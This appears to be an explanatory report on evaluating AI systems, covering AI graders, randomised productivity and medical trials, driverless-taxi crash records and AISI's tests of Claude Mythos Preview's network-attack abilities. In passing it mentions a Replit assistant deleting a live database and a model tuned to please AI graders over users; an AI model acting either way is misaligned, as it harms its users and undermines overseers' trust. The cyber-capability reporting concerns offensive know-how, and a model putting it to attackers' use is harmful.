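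AI judges may also favor the same qualities as the models they grade. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, an AI judge would overrate that model in particular and might get even the ranking wrong.

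The problem is smaller for some kinds of work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, the automatic grader agrees with human experts only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. AI judges should also improve as agents learn to use professional software, though they would still need new human verdicts for each new model.

In the meantime, an AI judge could reduce human work without having the final say. It accepted 45 of Opus 4.8's 240 projects (18.8%). Three people could review those 45 in about 26 hours, instead of 137 hours for all 240, and would reject the ones that shouldn't have passed. They would also need to check a random sample of the 195 projects the AI judge rejected, to see whether it was turning down good work.

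## Randomised trials of people working with AI

In the tests of finished work, an AI system did a job alone and professionals judged the result. Most businesses instead give the system to their staff, and want to know whether the staff then work faster or better. A system with a high benchmark score may not help them, because explaining a problem to it, then checking and repairing its answer, can take longer than doing the job without it. Users may also leave out a fact the system needs, or ignore a correct answer.

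Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, since the users may be more skilled or have easier work. In a randomised trial, researchers use something like a coin flip to decide who gets the tool or which tasks people may use it for. Everything else then differs between the groups only by chance, including things nobody thought to measure. If $Y$ is the outcome, such as the hours a task takes, the researchers estimate

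$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{access}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{no access}].$$

This is the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people use it. An employer deciding whether to pay for a tool usually needs to know this effect, because the staff will decide when to use it.

### METR's first trial with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, allowing it on 136 tasks and banning it on 110.

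METR had the developers define their tasks before it randomly assigned them, because AI can change how people divide up their work. For example, a developer using AI might split one change into three tasks, which would increase the number of tasks completed but not the amount of work done.

When METR allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for the tasks with AI allowed, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

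The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they needed 80 minutes with it, but they needed 119 on average. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers got this wrong even though they recorded their own working times, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Each developer had to guess how long a task would have taken under the other condition. They were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, and misjudged only AI's effect on those times.

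Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to help with, and the models lacked much of the developers' unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues think these things contributed to the slowdown but call their analysis of the causes speculative.

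Earlier trials found that AI saves time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do a set task, and those with AI took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. Both results can be right, and Becker and colleagues say theirs is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why the second trial was unreliable

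METR started a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

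| Problem | What happens to the data | Estimated time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers refuse to take part | The people who expect most from AI are missing | Too low |
| Some hold back tasks | The tasks on which AI would help most are missing | Too low |
| Some don't finish tasks on which they may not use AI | The slowest times without AI are probably missing | Probably too low |
| Some run several agents at once | Recorded times may include other work, or leave out supervision | Too low or too high |
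| The quality of the work differs with and without AI | The times are for different amounts of work | Too low or too high |

The first problem is that developers who think AI saves them a lot of time are the least likely to join, because participants have to do about half of the submitted work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

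Developers who joined could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR they left some out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work.

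Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem for the comparison, because they drop out after tasks have been randomly assigned. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people tend to give up on the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

It is harder to guess whether the timing problem makes AI look faster or slower. A developer may start an agent and do something else for an hour while it works. Recording the full hour makes AI look slow, but if the developer records only the five minutes spent writing the instructions, that may leave out the time needed to check on the agent and get back into the task. METR doesn't say which way the errors go.

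METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. The bound isn't strict, because the sampling error and the timing problem could make the estimates too high or too low. METR also notes that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It believes developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

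This kind of selection gets worse as AI improves, because the more time a tool saves, the fewer people will agree to work without it and the more a trial has to pay them. The 19% slowdown was measured with models from early 2025, so quoting it as a fact about current tools underrates them.

METR listed several possible changes to the design, all with drawbacks. Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce bias in which tasks developers submit, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR does not seem to have published results from a redesigned trial.

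### What people say AI does for them

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The speedup from AI differs from the value it adds because people take on extra work once it takes less time. Say AI lets a researcher build a chart tool in one hour instead of ten, but the tool is worth only two hours of the researcher's time. The researcher would not have built it without AI, so the gain is equivalent to one hour, even though the task went ten times as fast.

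Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen users may have been more likely to respond.

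In the first trial, the developers overestimated the time they saved by about 40 percentage points. Someone who reports working three times as fast is claiming to take 67% less time. Subtracting 40 points would leave a saving of 27%, or about 1.4 times the speed. This is only an illustration, because the 40 points come from 16 people using much older tools, and METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people.

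### Medical advice for the public

Trials in medicine usually measure whether people reach the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems as if they were having them at home. They had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed the correct answers beforehand.

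Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
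| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models nearly always suggested a relevant condition when given the full description, but in conversations with users they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information.

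The second loss came after the model answered, when users chose which suggestions to keep. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The users' final lists were shorter but only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

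Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

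The data come from August to October 2024, so the trial can't show how well people do with current models. One of its authors, a GP, replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems. Users plausibly still leave out information, but a newer model might ask better questions. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly.

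### A newer model in the hands of doctors

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without AI. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

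The clinicians in the AI group first answered without AI, and only 25.4% of those answers were right. Their accuracy rose by 32 points after they used GPT-5, but it was 20 points higher than the control group's. The two groups may have differed by chance, or the clinicians with AI may have tried less hard on their first answer because they knew help was coming. Without a control group, the study would have counted any such lack of effort as a benefit of GPT-5.

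GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician had first been wrong, but the clinician accepted the correction in only 85 of them. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that a wrong suggestion turned only one of 69 right answers wrong. This is limited evidence that clinicians resist wrong suggestions, because GPT-5 was probably also right for many of those 69 answers, which gave the clinician no reason to change them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions without knowing that the model's answer or its citations were wrong in some cases. The model improved accuracy overall but also led physicians to rely on it when it was wrong.

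The two diagnosis trials also differed in design, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to GPT-5 alone. Bentegeac and colleagues showed clinicians a suggestion based on the whole case, so no patient could leave out a symptom. Their control group had no help, whereas Bean's could search the web. They cite an earlier trial in which doctors in both groups could use ordinary reference sources, and access to a language model made no clear difference.

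### Trials in working clinics

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because an officer who had learned something from the AI with one patient would still know it when treating the next.

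Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of the officers with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those officers' patients, against 2.0% in the other group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

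Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be about a quarter of all failures, and the AI cost four cents per patient. The trial was too small to show whether that benefit is real. Officers often disregarded the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 918 to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 195.

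In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, use it with staff support, or go straight to the specialist. The chatbot wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used it alone than for those who went straight in, at 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. Counting the time specialists spent reading the reports, the reduction in their time was about 24%. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up, but they rated communication with the doctor as easier. They knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings.

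### How far a result carries

A trial measures the effect of one tool on one group of users during one period, and the size of that effect may not carry over to other tools, users or periods. The reasons for the effect, such as patients leaving out symptoms or clinicians ignoring good advice, are more likely to carry over, and a hospital can look for them when it tries a newer model.

Trials also tend to finish after the tool has changed. Researchers have to choose the tool, recruit people, follow them up and analyse the results, and peer review adds months. Switching to a better model halfway would mix the effects of two tools. Bentegeac and colleagues published their GPT-5 results three days before GPT-5.6 entered its restricted preview. METR avoided this problem by letting developers use any tools they liked, but its second estimate therefore covers a mixture of tools and can't show how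 much any one of them helped.

A company could run its own trial on its current tool, if it has enough work to randomise. METR's trial of 246 tasks had a confidence interval of roughly 18 points either way, which is too wide to detect a saving of 10%. Halving the interval takes about four times as many tasks, or nearly 1,000. Twenty programmers who each finish ten tasks a week would complete that many in five weeks, provided they agreed to do half of them without AI.

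## Records from systems in partial use

Once a system is in limited use, its developer can count how often it fails and doesn't need to ask anyone to work without it. Driverless taxis have the longest public record of this kind, because companies have released them one city at a time. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023.

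### Operating domains

An *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the engineering body SAE International's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving within their domain and nobody has to watch. No car can yet do this everywhere, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers.)

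A crash rate is an average over the conditions the cars have met. If a share $w_k$ of the miles falls in condition $k$, where the crash rate is $r_k$, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

A fleet's average crash rate is weighted by the miles driven in each condition, so it doesn't reflect the danger of conditions in which the cars have never driven. Suppose a fleet that has driven only on city streets has one crash per million miles. If it then does 5% of its driving on a new kind of road, where it has 20 crashes per million miles, its overall rate nearly doubles to 1.95.

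Waymo's cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction at least 13 times in April and May 2026, American Bazaar (2026) reports. The software had either missed the closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone in California. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city.

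Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash count. The Arizona newspaper article *Data* found no Phoenix freeway construction incidents in the federal crash data, although six of the 13 earlier incidents happened there.

Weather can also create conditions that the cars don't handle well. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather, after some cars drove into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The cities in Waymo's published crash comparison get very little snow, so driving in snow remains largely untested.

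### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human death rate they used as 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes

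$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before they released the cars.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and have almost certainly passed 275 million since. This doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public.

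The record also includes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. The death counts because the bound ignores fault. Even if it were the only death in Waymo's whole record, the company would need about 435 million miles to show parity with the national death rate. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, and would have one or none about 20% of the time. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough baseline for taxis on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

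Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared much sooner. RAND gives the 2015 rate as 78 injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matches that rate after about 3.8 million miles without an injury.

### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo publishes regular comparisons with human drivers. The latest covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

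| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

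The human figures come from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human group, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. Comparing the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high as it is relative to that of human drivers.

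Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which it assumes are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The airbag and serious-injury figures aren't corrected for underreporting, which probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day.

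Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so its results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Emergency braking can't explain most of the difference. By Waymo's figures, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent only about an eighth of the total. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for people driving recent models. Neither the calculation nor the study shows how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

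#### The insurers' study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe IIHS's own comparison in *Rise of the machines*. Companies have to report many trivial bumps that a private driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

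On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although the method is different. The study isn't fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies. It also ends in 2024, before Waymo did most of its driving.

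In Waymo's data, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). IIHS, which counted all crashes worth reporting to the police, found the opposite, with reductions of 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Differences in what people report to the police in each city may partly explain this. In both comparisons, Waymo had lower crash rates than human drivers in both cities, which is good evidence that its record carried over from Phoenix to denser streets. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

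### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started much later, launching its service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each carrying an employee as a *safety monitor* who could stop the car. According to Fortune (2025), the service still had no unsupervised miles in July, and investors wanted to know how soon Tesla would expand from ten cars to thousands. In November, *Own Tesla Stock?* (Samaha, 2025) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected the cars to run without safety drivers by 2026.

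Tesla's count of driverless miles begins on 22 January 2026, so the first step came only about three weeks late. Expansion was slower. In July, Tesla cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running unsupervised until August, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

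By 18 October, Tesla's driverless cars had covered 3.1 million miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* describes Tesla's safety report, which lists zero injuries, zero airbag deployments and zero collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It also estimates how many of each human drivers would have caused over the same distance. If the estimate for one type of incident is $m$, cars as dangerous as the average human driver would have about an $e^{-m}$ chance of causing none.

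| Outcome | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance that they would have none |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with injuries | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collisions with airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |

The third zero therefore provides almost no evidence. The first is weaker than it looks because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo's method would have included it. This matters because driverless cars avoid hitting other vehicles better than they avoid being hit. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit by others only 40% less often.

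The airbag count is the best of the three, since the first-contact rule doesn't apply to it. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers is sound, the count is fairly good evidence that the cars have fewer crashes of that severity than people do in the places where Tesla runs them. But Austin accounts for 68% of the miles, and the cars drove only 113,000 miles in rain. At Tesla's estimated human rate, people would have caused about a third of one injury crash in that much rain, so the cars' having none there isn't evidence about their safety on wet roads. None of the 43 federal crash reports on the service involved a highway, and the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

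On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. It probably did, because Tesla's driverless counter rose by about 530,000 miles in the week to 25 October, and at that pace it would have reached only about 6.5 million by the announcement.

Tesla has more than 1,300 robotaxis, most of them in Texas and Florida. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

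### Hidden human help

A crash that a safety monitor prevents doesn't appear in the crash data. Fortune (2026) put Tesla's early record at 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, nearly all with a monitor on board. If the monitors had prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the software alone would have crashed once every 28,500 miles, or once every 5,700 if they had prevented nine out of ten. Electrek pointed out that there were no data on how often the monitors stepped in. Tesla's October report avoids the problem by leaving out miles with monitors.

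Driverless cars still get help from a distance. In unclear situations, Waymo's software can request information from a remote worker, but it keeps driving the car. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement meets industry standards. At Tesla, remote staff can also take control. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports and questions whether the cars are really at Level 4. This count doesn't show how often the cars need help, because crash reports include only cases that ended in a crash. The federal form also doesn't distinguish between remote advice and remote driving.

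Remote staff can also receive more requests than they can handle. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to much of San Francisco, including the traffic lights. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dead light as an all-way stop, but many stopped and sent requests for help faster than the staff could answer them. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* reports that cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. People had to move about 60 of them by hand, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

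Staff who can handle a fleet's requests for help on an ordinary day may be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Suppose a thousand cars each need two minutes of help a day. If the requests are spread evenly over 24 hours, they keep between one and two workers busy. If all the cars need help at the same time, ten workers take more than three hours to get through them. A city judging such a system therefore needs to know how many cars the staff can help at once, as well as the number of requests per mile.

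### Reporting by duty and by choice

Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not their mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged that 89 Waymo crashes and 50 crashes by its former rival Cruise were serious enough to report to the police, but those counts can't show which company was safer because Cruise's mileage was unavailable. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. A company with a worse crash rate could choose not to publish its mileage.

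Raw counts are misleading in other ways. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 reported crashes in six months, but in about 41% of Waymo's collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025, so totals from before and after that date aren't comparable.

Companies can keep crash descriptions confidential, as Tesla did for a long time. Electrek argued that this meant nobody could be confident that Tesla was learning from its crashes. In May 2026 Tesla released the full reports on 17 incidents. Most were minor, such as scraped kerbs and clipped mirrors, according to *FULL CONTEXT* (Alvarez, 2026), so the secrecy had hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. Tesla still withholds the descriptions of four crashes in September involving test versions of its new Cybercab, two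 of which caused minor injuries.

Many failures are not crashes, so the federal order doesn't cover them. The full extent of the trouble during the San Francisco blackout became known through public hearings and city documents. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies' summary statistics can work as publicity and play down rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. His criticism is fair when Waymo's figures are used to judge its overall effect on a city, but it doesn't weaken the finding on injuries.

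### Does an update reset the record?

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, so its 82% is an average over past versions rather than a measure of the one on the road today. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that safety researchers often pool different versions of a technology.

If every update reset the count of miles, a company could never finish measuring deaths, because it would have to drive another 275 million miles each time. Injuries take far fewer miles to measure. In 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 crashes with injuries and Waymo's average version would have three or four, so a new version that had twelve would stand out clearly. Waymo's cars cover that distance in less than three weeks, so the company could publish injury results for each major release.

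How much of the old record still applies depends on what the update changed. Most of it still applies after a new map of one district, but little of it may apply after a new driving model. Before each release, Waymo tests the new version and writes what it calls a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the version is safe enough. The crash record then shows whether that judgement was right. Fixes also need to be judged on their own record. Waymo said in May that its software needed improvement around construction zones, and its cars were driving into them again in November.

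### What is missing for language-model agents

Companies are also releasing language-model agents gradually, but there is far less public data on them. No developer appears to publish how many tasks its customers' agents attempt and how many go seriously wrong. Individual failures become known, such as the Replit assistant that deleted a live database, but the public can't calculate a failure rate without the total number of tasks. No rule like the federal crash order seems to require companies to report ordinary failures, such as a wrong refund or a lost file.

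OpenAI disclosed what share of its research intern's successful tasks involved human intervention. This is more than Tesla has published about its safety monitors, but it covers only OpenAI's own staff and leaves out failed tasks. The record of the trial in which an agent published an iPhone app includes all five interventions, but it covers only one run.

Even a developer that wanted to publish a proper record would struggle to find a unit for measuring an agent's use. Miles driven on the same street are roughly comparable between cars, but an agent's task may be a one-line email or a week of research. There is often no human baseline either. The police record crashes by human drivers, but few shops know how often their staff refund the wrong amount.

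A company can still build its own record. A shop might let an agent issue refunds of up to \$50 and log every attempt, staff correction and complaint, along with the model version. If it then checks 3,000 refunds and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1% for small refunds handled by that version with that amount of supervision. If the shop raises the limit to \$5,000, that record doesn't cover the larger refunds, just as Waymo's earlier record didn't cover freeways when it started driving on them. Staff should approve the large refunds until the shop has a separate record for them.

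## How outsiders tested the claims for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to repair their own products.

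Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's claims. The company withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. Withholding them for that reason is sensible and standard practice, but it left the public with a handful of examples that Anthropic had picked.

Some critics called the restriction a publicity stunt. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Even if Anthropic was short of capacity, the model could also be dangerous.

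### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) splits Anthropic's claim into two parts, finding flaws in a program and exploiting them. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use a known weakness to make the program do something its owner forbids. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can do a lot just by finding flaws.

Anthropic's case for the restriction rested mainly on the new model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. In April Anthropic described the models already on sale as "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but much less effective at exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the new model's ability to build complete attacks. Evidence that older models also find flaws therefore doesn't contradict the main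 reason for the restriction, though it counts against the broader claim of a leap in both finding and exploiting them.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model before its release to partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any puzzle at this level before April 2025.

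Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack takes many steps across many machines, so AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the equipment, so the failure didn't show how well it could attack the equipment itself.

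In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Two equally good models with nine successes between them on The Last Ones would split those successes 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. No other model had completed the second network, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

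Both networks were easy targets because they had no defensive software and no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It also started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. An organisation with weak security should take this seriously, but the result is much weaker evidence about the risk to a bank with a good security team.

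The tests may understate the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of an attempt of that length at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much per token, which suggests around $425 per attempt. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so each completed attack would cost about $700, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time usually would.

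### How Mythos Preview came to look no better than GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and sceptics pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed. Epoch AI found two reasons the models had looked equal.

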